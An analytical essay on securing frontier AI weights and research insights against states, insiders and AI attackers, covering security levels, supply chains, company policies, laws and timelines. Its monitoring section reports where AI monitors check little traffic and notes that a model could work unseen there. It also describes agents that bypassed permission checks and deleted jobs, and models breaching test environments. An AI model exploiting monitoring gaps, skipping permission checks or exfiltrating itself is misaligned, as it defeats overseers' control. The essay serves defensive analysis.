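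Research insights are harder to protect than model weights, which are one large file that a developer can keep on guarded servers. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and many employees need them to do their jobs. The most valuable insights are no harder to steal than the rest. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A researcher can also take the knowledge to a new employer, and California doesn't enforce most agreements that would stop someone from joining a competitor.

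The study defines five insight security levels against the same five attacker classes as before. Each level builds on that level's protections for weights and separates research knowledge more strictly.

| Level | Separation of research knowledge | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond basic security | Very small |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Small |
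| 3 | Named compartments with lists of authorised people | No personal devices for research, spot checks |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | Travel rules, searches on leaving, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments | No remote work, living quarters on site |

The levels draw on a workshop in May 2025, written contributions and interviews, with 20 participants in all. The participants considered intelligence gathering through people, such as through bribery or careless conversation, the most serious threat. They disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing. Most of those with an intelligence background thought these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or too expensive. Only one participant was included as an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to what would stop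 a spy than to how much the measures would harm research. The workshop also took place before the hacking models of 2026.

Dean defines a serious leak as 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of research from the past month. He compares this with 2 terabytes for the weights and calls the difference "around a million times". His own figures give

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000 bytes = 2,000,000,000,

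or two billion. A million would be about right for a complete training program of 50,000 lines, which takes up roughly 2 megabytes. One kilobyte is about 170 words, or just over a minute of speech. Even a link limited to 2.5 kilobits a second, which would hold back 100-fold compressed weights for two years, would let it out in about three seconds.

A developer may therefore keep its weights safe and still lose the recipe for them. The thief would need computing power, data and skilled staff to make a model from the recipe. A criminal group could probably only sell it, but a rival state or company could use it to make one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year. A rival that stole a full year's progress might need only a third as much computing power to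 catch up.

Some insights lose their value quickly because other researchers discover them or find something better, so a spy who keeps reporting may be more useful than one large theft. Other insights are too complicated to explain in a kilobyte. This limits the damage from a single overheard conversation but gives little protection against an employee who leaks secrets for years. Dean expects security for research secrets to reach the top level only in 2028, some months after security for weights.

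### Chips, buildings and outside code

A developer also depends on people it doesn't employ. The formula for insiders applies to suppliers as well. If a system contains 1,000 outside software packages and each has a 0.1% chance of carrying malicious code, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 100 packages it falls to about 10%. (The figures are invented.)

Software is the easiest place for a weak attacker to start. The experts in RAND's 2026 study rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible even for amateurs, because anyone can publish an open-source package or offer improvements to one. Compromising hardware usually takes physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer. At level 3, the study calls for developers to audit outside packages and stay on a specific version, so that malicious updates aren't installed automatically. But security patches aren't installed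 automatically either, which matters more when attackers can quickly turn a published patch into an attack.

For hardware, the SL5 Task Force's draft standard follows NIST's existing guidance on supply chains. It asks developers to list suppliers by how critical they are, keep checking them, and pass the same requirements on to subcontractors. Developers also have to test components for counterfeits and tampering. Where they can, they should buy from several suppliers, so that an attacker who compromises one doesn't reach everything. Using several suppliers is realistic for cables and encryption devices, but harder for the most powerful AI chips, which few companies make.

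Those chips also lack some of the protection SL5 needs. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and checks on the code depend on the security of a separate processor, while the standard calls for the AI chip to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. The same applies to firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A developer can ask for changes, but they take years to reach a finished product, so the developer has to ask while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

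Security flaws introduced during construction are even harder to correct afterwards. In 1985 the United States stopped work on a new embassy in Moscow after finding that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. An AI developer needs to vet the builders and watch them at work, because later inspections may miss devices inside the walls. The draft standard lets a company's own security officer certify that a building meets the rules. The Task Force doesn't know how much assurance this gives compared with government approval.

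### When AI writes the code

As AI systems write more of the world's software, the company behind a widely used model becomes a supplier to thousands of projects. If the model tends to make a particular mistake, the same flaw may appear in many independently maintained packages. An attacker might be able to cause such a flaw by poisoning the model's training data. Buying software from two suppliers offers less protection, because both may have used the same model.

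The usual checks on suppliers also become less informative. The SL5 Task Force includes screening of the people who develop components, but a background check on a programmer reveals little about code that a model wrote. A developer can compile the same source code on two separate systems and compare the results. This exposes tampering during compilation, but not flaws that were already in the source.

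AI can also reduce the number of suppliers a developer relies on. A developer could ask a model to write the few functions it needs from a large outside package, then stop using the package. The new code could be safer than the original if people understand its specification and there is a proof that the code meets it. Otherwise, the developer has replaced code that many people have used and examined with code that hardly anyone has read.

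A cloud-based AI coding assistant may leak research secrets because it sends parts of the developer's code to another company. From level 4 upward, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out assistants that don't run locally. A frontier developer can use its own model instead, but that model may be the insider threat it is guarding against. An older or weaker model would be easier to trust but would probably miss more flaws.

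## How far present practice falls short

Developers publish little about which of these measures they already use. The public evidence is mainly a rating from unnamed sources and the developers' own accounts, and the two agree fairly well.

### The December rating

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its report relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, and Reuters couldn't verify the rating.

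"At or just below" SL3 covers a wide range of protection against attackers. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop a crime syndicate, while one at SL2 may stop only a lone professional. The difference in security measures may be small, though, since a developer that lacks a single item on the SL3 list is formally still at SL2. If the assessors used RAND's 2024 list as a checklist, the companies may also stop only weaker attackers than their rating implies, because attackers now have better AI models.

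It is hard for outsiders to judge how secure an AI company is. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, points out that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, because proving that a defence works would mean revealing details that also help attackers. Assessors who see only part of a company's systems may miss defences and rate its security too low, or miss weaknesses and rate it too high.

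An error of one level wouldn't change the main conclusion. Even a developer comfortably at SL3 would fall short against a state like China, which fits the judgement Gupta quotes from Brianna Rosen.

It is less clear how much this matters today. AI Lab Watch, writing before the models of 2026, thought that strong security was not yet necessary but would become so once AI made a company's staff about ten times faster. A rival who stole such a model could keep pace with the developer without being as cautious. On this view, states can already steal the weights, but a theft would not yet have its worst consequences.

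### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

Anthropic's account is consistent with the rating. In August 2026 the company published a report on the risks of its models, covering the period up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, describes the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic aims its protections at criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that combine several zero-days in one attack. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of defending against those attackers.

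RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a developer whose defences leave out sophisticated insiders is probably below SL3 on that point. Anthropic's admission is good evidence about its own security, because it knows its defences and gains little by understating them. The admission is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems and would prefer not to look worse than they do.

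The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, computers that run only approved programs, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten and didn't say which six. Readers also can't tell much about a control's strength from its name. A limit on outgoing data could delay a thief by two years or by an afternoon, depending on the rate.

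Anthropic expects weight security to get harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and attackers benefit from better models faster than defenders do. When a developer checks its customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, it also closes off easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

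This applies especially to models a company keeps for itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a model it doesn't plan to release. Nobody can buy access to such a model or distil it through a customer account, which leaves theft as the main way to get it. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its assessment of this model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. A developer in that position may not notice when one of its models becomes slightly superhuman.

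### How much of the model's work anyone checks

The report also shows how closely Anthropic watches its models as possible insider threats. Two AI monitors read records of the models' internal work after the fact, but for most kinds of traffic they read only a sample. The table gives the share of each kind that they read, as reported by ai.rud.is. The last column assumes that a model sends 100 harmful messages and that the monitors pick messages at random.

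| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of 100 harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning in common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | Almost 100% |
| Other written reasoning that involves tools | 5% | 99% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% |

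Monitoring coverage is good where Anthropic expects agents to work and poor elsewhere. A model that knew which software the monitors cover well could do its harmful work in software from the last two rows. A monitor can also check a message and miss what is wrong with it. After a second stage filters out false alarms, researchers read about 50 cases a week.

Anthropic didn't log all of its employees' AI use. In one case, an employee whose use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the agents, but monitoring still doesn't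 cover every employee or all work on sensitive clusters.

Anthropic nevertheless argues that it would catch a model that tried to copy itself out of the company's systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the company's report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that today's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, but he is unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out. His best evidence is that Anthropic didn't notice its models had breached outside organisations until OpenAI's disclosures led it to search its records.

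Other developers may do no better. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says companies often run their newest models internally without the safeguards they apply to public versions. Chan also said the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable". If he is right, checking 100% of messages would help less than the table suggests.

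### How Anthropic narrowed its insider requirement

Anthropic's policy used to exclude fewer insiders. It grades safeguards by AI Safety Levels, which are separate from RAND's levels. The third, ASL-3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, a revision of 14 May 2025, which the company called minor, extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

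AI Lab Watch disagreed. The new exception covered people who can request access to systems that process the weights, which probably includes many employees. An outsider who hacks one of these employees can make the same request in that person's name, so a developer that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. Suppose 300 employees can request access and attackers have a 1% chance of taking over each one's account in a year. The chance that they take over at least one is

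1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

(The figures are invented.) A second approver reduces the danger, because the attacker then has to deceive or hack that person too.

AI Lab Watch also presumed that Anthropic made the change because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections, eight days later, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Although the revised standard left insiders out, Anthropic's plans from October 2024 already included a programme against insider threats, temporary instead of permanent access to weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps for listening devices. Such a sweep might have found the recorder in OpenAI's conference room.

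### What the companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also promised a later standard, ASL-4, that would protect model weights from states. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

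Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

Anthropic's strictest recommendations apply to AI that could replace all of a company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress. For that stage, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also recommends that developers be able to restrain insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, which is far more than ASL-3 requires. For the same stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep logs of all critical development work,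 and have AI search those logs for threats from people and models. It had started the research projects by April 2026, but the detailed targets are public goals rather than firm commitments.

Anthropic recommends SL4, which isn't meant to stop the top-priority operations of top-tier states. This is odd, because Anthropic also wants developers to show that theft wouldn't help even users backed by those states to cause a catastrophe. It partly resolves this by tying the requirement to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement. Developers that had joined such an agreement wouldn't have to treat each other as threats, but they would still have to guard against criminals and states that stayed out. If a slightly superhuman model became available to those groups, the required security would rise, even though the level named in the policy was still SL4.

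OpenAI's promises are less specific. AI Lab Watch's review of the company's safety framework found that its "High" security standard named no attackers and seemed roughly equivalent to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had left its "Critical" standard for later. A vague or missing standard is a practical problem now that GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. The framework also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI said so publicly and stayed more protective than that competitor.

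OpenAI's practice may be better than its written standard. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Babel, that OpenAI ran much of its technology on computers cut off from the internet, and that other internet connections needed specific approval. Staff on secret projects had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared offices, and some rooms opened only to a fingerprint. But the account came from people at the company, and the escapes of 2026 showed that at least some internal systems still had a way out.

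Google DeepMind recommends specific security levels, from about SL2 to about SL4. AI Lab Watch interprets SL4 as applying once people are largely out of the loop in AI research, and SL3 as applying slightly earlier. But these are recommendations to the whole industry, and DeepMind says its own adoption may depend on whether other developers follow them too.

None of these policies commits a company to SL5, and all three allow for competitors who do less.

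### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't specify how strong an attacker the developer must be able to stop, so a framework that covers criminals but not states can comply.

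The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the infrastructure they run on. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, describes one way to comply. Each company sets a security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. It must include outside attackers without state backing, insiders, and any others it should expect given what its models can do now and will be able to do. The code also treats self-exfiltration and sabotage by models as insider threats. The code comes closer than SB 53 to what slightly superhuman AI would require, because the goal has to rise as models improve, but each company still chooses its own goal.

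GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for SB 53, the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. These laws make promises that companies wrote for themselves more binding, which gives outsiders some means of holding companies to them. The laws may also lead companies to promise less, because they might have to defend their promises in court. Anthropic handles the specific legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so its public policy can set goals that the law doesn't enforce.

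### Gaps of degree and gaps of kind

The table compares present security practice with what is needed now and what slightly superhuman AI would require. Its first column draws on what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed, and other developers may do more or less.

| Area | Present practice | Present need | Later requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Filtered internet access, limits on outgoing data, some offline systems | Few copies of the weights, with hardware limits around them | Weight enclaves, with limits low enough for heavily compressed weights |
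| Software | Approved programs only, regular updates, central monitoring | Repairs within days, constant AI-assisted searches for flaws | A small trusted computing base, with proofs for its most critical parts |
| Encryption | Standard methods, while the industry urges a faster move to post-quantum ones | Post-quantum keys and signatures, including those built into hardware | Hybrid methods that are quick to replace, with physical limits as a backup |
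| Staff | Two-person approval for weights, need-to-know rules for some research | Thorough vetting, and defences that cover insiders with access | Approvals that neither an impostor nor a persuasive model can obtain |
| Suppliers | Scans of outside code, while some vendors vet their own workers | Direct checks on vendors, audits of outside code | Chips that protect themselves, buildings vetted from the start of construction |
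| The model as insider | Partial monitoring, safeguards off in some tests | Complete records, test systems with no way out | Isolation and checks that hold even if the model works against them |

Some of these gaps are a matter of degree, and developers could close them by doing more of what they already do. Monitoring is the clearest example. Going from checking 0.2% of a type of traffic to checking all of it takes 500 times as much monitoring, which is expensive but requires no invention. Checks on vendors are another example. About 50,000 people who gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside vendors had passed only those vendors' own checks, according to ai.rud.is. In April 2026, some vendors' contractors obtained an access key that let them use models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They didn't reach the weights, and Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of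 learning about it. Stricter checks on vendors would be slow and unpopular, but every large defence contractor knows how to do them.

Gaps of degree also explain much of what went wrong in 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic traced three of its incidents to a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment. Someone could have found the mistake by checking whether the environment was connected to the internet.

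A gap is one of kind when the security measure doesn't exist or nobody has tested it. No developer has publicly shown a weight enclave that holds a frontier model behind a hardware limit. The most powerful AI chips aren't yet secure when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nobody has tested a defended company network for weeks against a slightly superhuman attacker, so developers can't know which of their layers of defense would hold. More money helps with all of these, but it has to pay for research and construction before it improves security.

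Some gaps of kind already exist. Developers already need to defend against the top operations of the most capable states, and nobody has built an SL5 system. A developer could close every gap of degree in the table and still be unable to stop China's best team.

A gap in degree can also become a gap in kind. As long as monitors understand what they read, developers can close the gap in monitoring by checking more of a model's output. Once a model can write code whose purpose neither people nor weaker models can work out, reading all of it won't be enough, and developers will need a different kind of check.

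### Why the gap persists

Gaps of kind persist partly because the work is difficult, but gaps of degree need another explanation. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written in early 2025 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that the main obstacle to security is that limits on access slow research, and that direct costs such as staff and equipment matter less.

Speed matters because no leading company is far ahead of the others. Brundage thought that none led its nearest competitor by more than a few months. A company that slows its research by 10% falls 1.2 months behind in a year, which it might accept. If it slows by 50%, it falls six months behind and probably loses its place among the leaders. Researchers who dislike security restrictions can also leave for a nearby competitor.

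Strict security protects a company's lead only against thieves, but if it slows research, the company loses time against every competitor. Suppose a theft would erase a developer's three-month lead, and strict measures would cut the yearly chance of theft from 50% to 10% but slow research by 10%. The measures would then save an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 months a year against the thief, but the slowdown would lose the developer the same amount of time against every competitor. A company that worries more about its American competitors than about a foreign state will see the measures as a loss.

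The company also bears all the costs of security and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a measure costs $500 million a year and cuts the chance of theft by ten percentage points. If a theft would do $2 billion of damage to the company and $10 billion to everyone else, the measure is worth $200 million to the company and $1.2 billion to society. The company will not buy it, although society would gain a net $700 million. Brundage adds that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case the company's reputation doesn't suffer either.

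Anthropic gives similar reasons for its rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Competition is a better reason for not pausing than for checking only 0.2% of some traffic, because monitoring records after the fact hardly slows research.

As a partial remedy, AI Lab Watch suggested that companies say what security would be appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit it when they fall short. Anthropic's separate industry recommendations come close to this, but they stop at SL4, and AI Lab Watch expected an honest answer to be SL5. Such statements show governments what companies might accept if a rule applied to all of them, though they don't make anyone safer by themselves.

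Lawsuits could shift some of the cost back to the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, as saying that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and regulators after similar mistakes. California has since sued OpenAI. But courts deal best with visible harm to a particular victim. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model's weights, the people it later harmed would struggle to trace the damage to the developer's security.

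### Brundage's case against despair

Some people conclude that developers should give up on defending against states, either because it can't work or because it would slow research too much. Brundage calls them security doomers. He accepts that companies can't protect everything and suspects that guarding a large share of algorithmic insights would cost too much, but he argues that companies can still protect the weights of their most important models.

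His main reason is that people can use a model through channels too narrow to leak its weights quickly, which is also the idea behind weight enclaves. He also cites secrets that people have protected while still using them. Nobody has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, even though the weapons have to be ready at all times. The private keys that certify websites are worth billions of dollars to a thief, but their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them. He expects costs to fall if governments pay for research and companies share what they learn, particularly about confidential computing, which in 2025 didn't yet scale to the largest models.

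He counts security as successful if stealing a model costs much more than making it again, so it doesn't have to be perfect. But it does have to improve as models become more expensive, even if attackers don't get any better. An attacker with a budget of $1 billion, the largest RAND considers, has little reason to steal a model that costs $100 million to train, but might well try to steal one that costs $5 billion.

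The events of 2026 support part of Brundage's case. No one reported the theft of a frontier model's weights in any of the incidents described so far. The contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview could use the model but not copy it, the distinction Brundage relies on. This is weak evidence, since a good spy would leave no sign and most of the incidents weren't attempts at theft. Companies have also started to share the work, as he had hoped. The draft SL5 standard gives every developer a common design, and in December eight technology companies jointly called for better encryption.

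Other evidence weakens his case. Brown and colleagues' work on compression suggests that a thief may have to move only a sixteenth of the data, so the channels need to be much narrower than the size of the weights implies. More seriously, his plan depends on companies controlling exactly what passes through each cable and testing those controls repeatedly. In 2026 they failed at an easier version of this task. Gallagher and colleagues report that Anthropic ran 141,006 security evaluations on systems that were supposed to have no internet access, and did not discover breaches that began in April until late July. Gregory Allen, a former official at the US Department of Defense, told them that Anthropic found the breaches because it started looking.

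These failures occurred in test environments, which companies probably guard less carefully than their weights, so the failures don't prove that the weights are exposed. But the same companies would have to run the enclaves, which have many more parts to misconfigure.

Brundage's examples also fit an outside thief better than a model that acts against its developer. A warhead, unlike a model, can't write software for the systems that guard it. The website keys are a closer comparison because computers use them constantly, but their security record is less reassuring than he suggests. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar used its signing systems to issue hundreds of false certificates without needing to take the keys. Similarly, a model could misuse the chips it runs on without its weights leaving the building, and most of Brundage's proposals would do little about that.

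## Whether there is enough time

A developer with enough money could buy more monitoring tomorrow, but it couldn't have a secure building finished by next month however much it spent. It therefore has to start preparing for a slightly superhuman attacker years before one exists. Whether it still has time depends on how long the slowest defences take to put in place and how soon the attacker arrives.

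### How long the defences take

The table compares slow measures from the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues with some quicker ones, and gives rough estimates of how long they take.

| Measure | Lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Full monitoring, two-person approval, fewer people with access | Weeks to months | Engineering work and resistance from staff |
| Post-quantum encryption in software | Months | Finding and replacing every old method |
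| Thorough vetting of staff | Months to years | Setting up the checks, and possibly changing the law |
| A shielded, vetted building | Years | Design, construction and inspection |
| AI chips that protect themselves | Years | The chip maker's design cycle |
| Reliable screening of incoming data | Unknown | Research that may not succeed |

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is aiming for 2028 or 2029. By then, a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page of the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the project. That estimate again assumes that the buildings and chips are already finished.

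The Institute thinks that, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that "we are not on track to have the optionality to deploy SL5".

An older estimate, which RAND suggested for some of the necessary research and development, is about five years. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, repeated it in a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, but said he didn't know enough to judge it. The five years would end in February 2029, within the Task Force's window, if the work had begun in earnest at the time of the talk, and in March 2030 if it began when the Task Force was founded.

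Ladish guessed that such security would cost roughly a third of an AI company's total budget. He was more hopeful about feasibility, because he thought the problem needed no new fundamental science.

These estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Ladish drew on RAND's work, and the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND.

### A national programme

Nevo argues that if American national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them. He proposes a programme led by the White House with work in five areas.

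The NSA would help audit the code that AI companies rely on, and DARPA would develop ways to rewrite and verify it. The government would share some of the hardware tamper-protection technology it has kept to itself, map the hardware supply chain down to single components, and perhaps keep a reserve of critical parts, as it does with oil. Federal agencies would design a screening process for staff, for which the nuclear industry offers a legal precedent. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and deception, and companies would have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found.

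The facilities are the most expensive part. After a feasibility study, the government would build small pilot sites that can run a model but not train one, and then full-scale secure data centres costing "tens of billions". It would own them and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories.

The pilot sites could matter most if time is short. Nevo suggests that they could also house a model whose need for strong protection becomes clear only after training. A developer could then secure its most dangerous model years before it could secure all its operations. But an attacker might already have copied the model from the less secure place where it was trained.

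People who work on AI security tend to agree that companies won't manage alone. Dean reports a poll of 27 people at a workshop in November 2024.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will probably steal a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030 | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| No company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and US government help | 63% | 19% | 19% |
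| With AI security as the top defence priority and over $100 billion, SL5 for a whole frontier AI project would take under six months | 22% | 22% | 56% |

The last answer doesn't contradict the Task Force's three to six months, because the question didn't assume years of preparation. People who attend such a workshop may also worry more than other experts. In a smaller poll in January 2025, ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that Stargate (OpenAI's giant data-centre project) or a cluster of similar size would meet SL5 before 2028.

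Former officials were still asking for government action in December 2026. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen wants companies to get classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

### When the attacker might arrive

Most forecasts of AI progress concern general ability or AI research, not hacking. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from November, Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, where superintelligence means systems much better than humans at almost everything. A slightly superhuman hacker would need much less ability than that, so on his view one would probably arrive sooner. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation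 board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano also sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

The companies' own expectations are only a little later. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues cited OpenAI's forecast of automated researchers by 2028. They also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI may be one or two years away from building its next generation on its own.

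Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the survey's definition requires AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could be the world's best hacker long before it was also an excellent lawyer and accountant, so an expert who accepts the 2050 date could still expect a slightly superhuman hacker soon.

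In April 2025, Dean forecast that the hacking horizon, measured against a team of five experts, would grow from 5 hours in December 2026 to 24 hours in April 2027 and 400 hours that August. That requires the horizon to double about every 1.8 months until April and then about once a month. AISI measured a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, so the forecast depends on a sharp acceleration that nobody has yet measured in hacking.

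If the measured trend simply continues, the 18 months from December 2026 to June 2028 contain 3.8 doublings and the 25 months to January 2029 contain 5.3:

2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14 and 2^(25/4.7) ≈ 40.

AI can now do tasks that take an expert 20 hours. By that estimate, it could do tasks that take 280 hours, or seven working weeks, by the middle of 2028, and tasks that take 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work, by January 2029.

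Progress may already be faster than that. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as saying that data from METR and Anthropic fit a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress over the past 6 to 12 months. He was describing AI progress in general, and hacking ability may not have sped up as much. If it has, its doubling time would be about 2.35 months.

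These rates are more useful when compared with a dangerous level of capability. The only published estimate of that level is a guess, based on the January 2025 workshop poll about when an AI could take over its server or escape from an SL4 data centre. Dean converts the answers into a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours. The table shows when a model would reach that horizon. One row uses Dean's figure for December 2026, and the other assumes today's best models are already ten times better than that.

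| Hacking horizon in December 2026 | If it doubles every 4.7 months | If it doubles every 2.35 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | July 2030 | October 2028 |
| 50 hours | April 2029 | February 2028 |

The dates fall on both sides of the Task Force's target, so the public evidence doesn't show whether defenders or attackers will be ready first. A developer would need to be quick and fairly lucky to have SL5 before February 2028, but would have a year or more to spare if the date were in 2030. Dean's own forecast, with its much faster doubling, reaches 3,000 hours around October 2027.

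The table also depends on Dean's horizon growing at the same rate as AISI's measure, which is based on single experts and an 80% success rate. The danger level could be wrong by a large factor, because ten people estimated it before any model had escaped a test environment at a major developer.

### Longer tasks and a defended enclave

A model that can do tasks 40 times as long won't necessarily be 40 times as likely to break into a weight enclave. Every task in AISI's tests has a solution, but a well-built enclave may have no way in over the network. If it has none, a model that can work for a year will fail just as one that can work for a day does. The physical limit on outgoing data also doesn't depend on how long a task the attacker can do.

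But if someone has left a connection open by mistake, the attack might take an expert only ten minutes, and today's models could manage it. The incidents of 2026 were closer to this case. A developer with poorly configured systems therefore can't assume it is safe until the horizon is long.

Most of the tests also had nobody watching for intruders, and a long attack gives defenders more time to notice it. Suppose they have a 1% chance of catching an intruder on any given day. An attack that takes 800 hours of human work, spread over 100 eight-hour days, would go unnoticed only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that did the same work in ten days would go unnoticed 90% of the time. Speed could therefore matter more than the length of task a model can handle, unless working faster also makes the attacker easier to spot. (The figures are invented.)

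### AI 2027's schedule so far

Dean also forecast that leading American companies would stay at level 2 security for their weights until 2026 and reach level 3 during that year. In his forecast, China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027. The US government then intervenes, and the leading company reaches level 5 at the end of 2027, about 12 months after it began moving up from level 3.

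The testable part of Dean's forecast has held up well. He predicted that the leading company would be at level 3.3 in December 2026, and the Financial Times reported OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below 3, so security is slightly behind the forecast. He was also at least partly right about the mechanism. He expected the main step to level 3 to be limits on high-bandwidth connections leaving data centres, and Anthropic now lists limits on outgoing data among its controls.

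This is modest evidence for the rest of the schedule. A rise of about one level in two years is easy to predict, and the claims that make the scenario alarming all concern 2027. It is too early to judge the theft, the government's response or the jump from level 3 to level 5.

If there is no news of the predicted theft by the middle of 2027, the forecast could be wrong, or the theft could have gone undetected. Ten workshop participants gave the US government a 47% chance of discovering such a theft within a month.

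Even if every date is right, the schedule doesn't leave enough time. Dean puts the leading company's weight security at level 4 in August 2027, when the company's AI is closest to slightly superhuman. The company reaches level 5 in December, about four months late, after a government effort that Dean himself thinks is faster than the polls suggest. The ten participants gave only a 33% chance that the government would respond to a discovered theft with an urgent push to level 5 within six months.

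### Whether AI can speed up the defence

Dean expects AI to do much of this work. In his scenario, the leading company has AIs that make its research 25 times faster by August 2027 and hacking agents that keep finding and repairing flaws. He tentatively expects both America and China to approach a point where defence has the advantage during 2028. If so, developers would only have to get through a year or two of danger.

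AI labour would help most with software, where it already finds flaws and writes proofs, and less with construction. Suppose, for illustration, that an SL5 site needs 12 months of design, programming and checking, followed by 24 months of building and chip production. AI that did the first part ten times faster would shorten the total from 36 months to about 25. To get below two years, the developer would also have to speed up builders, inspectors and chip factories. AI might design a chip faster too, but a factory would still need months to make it.

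Developers could also redesign their defences to rely more on software they have proved correct and less on special buildings. This would replace some slow construction with work that AI can speed up. They would still need physical protection, because a proof about software assumes that nobody has tampered with the machine.

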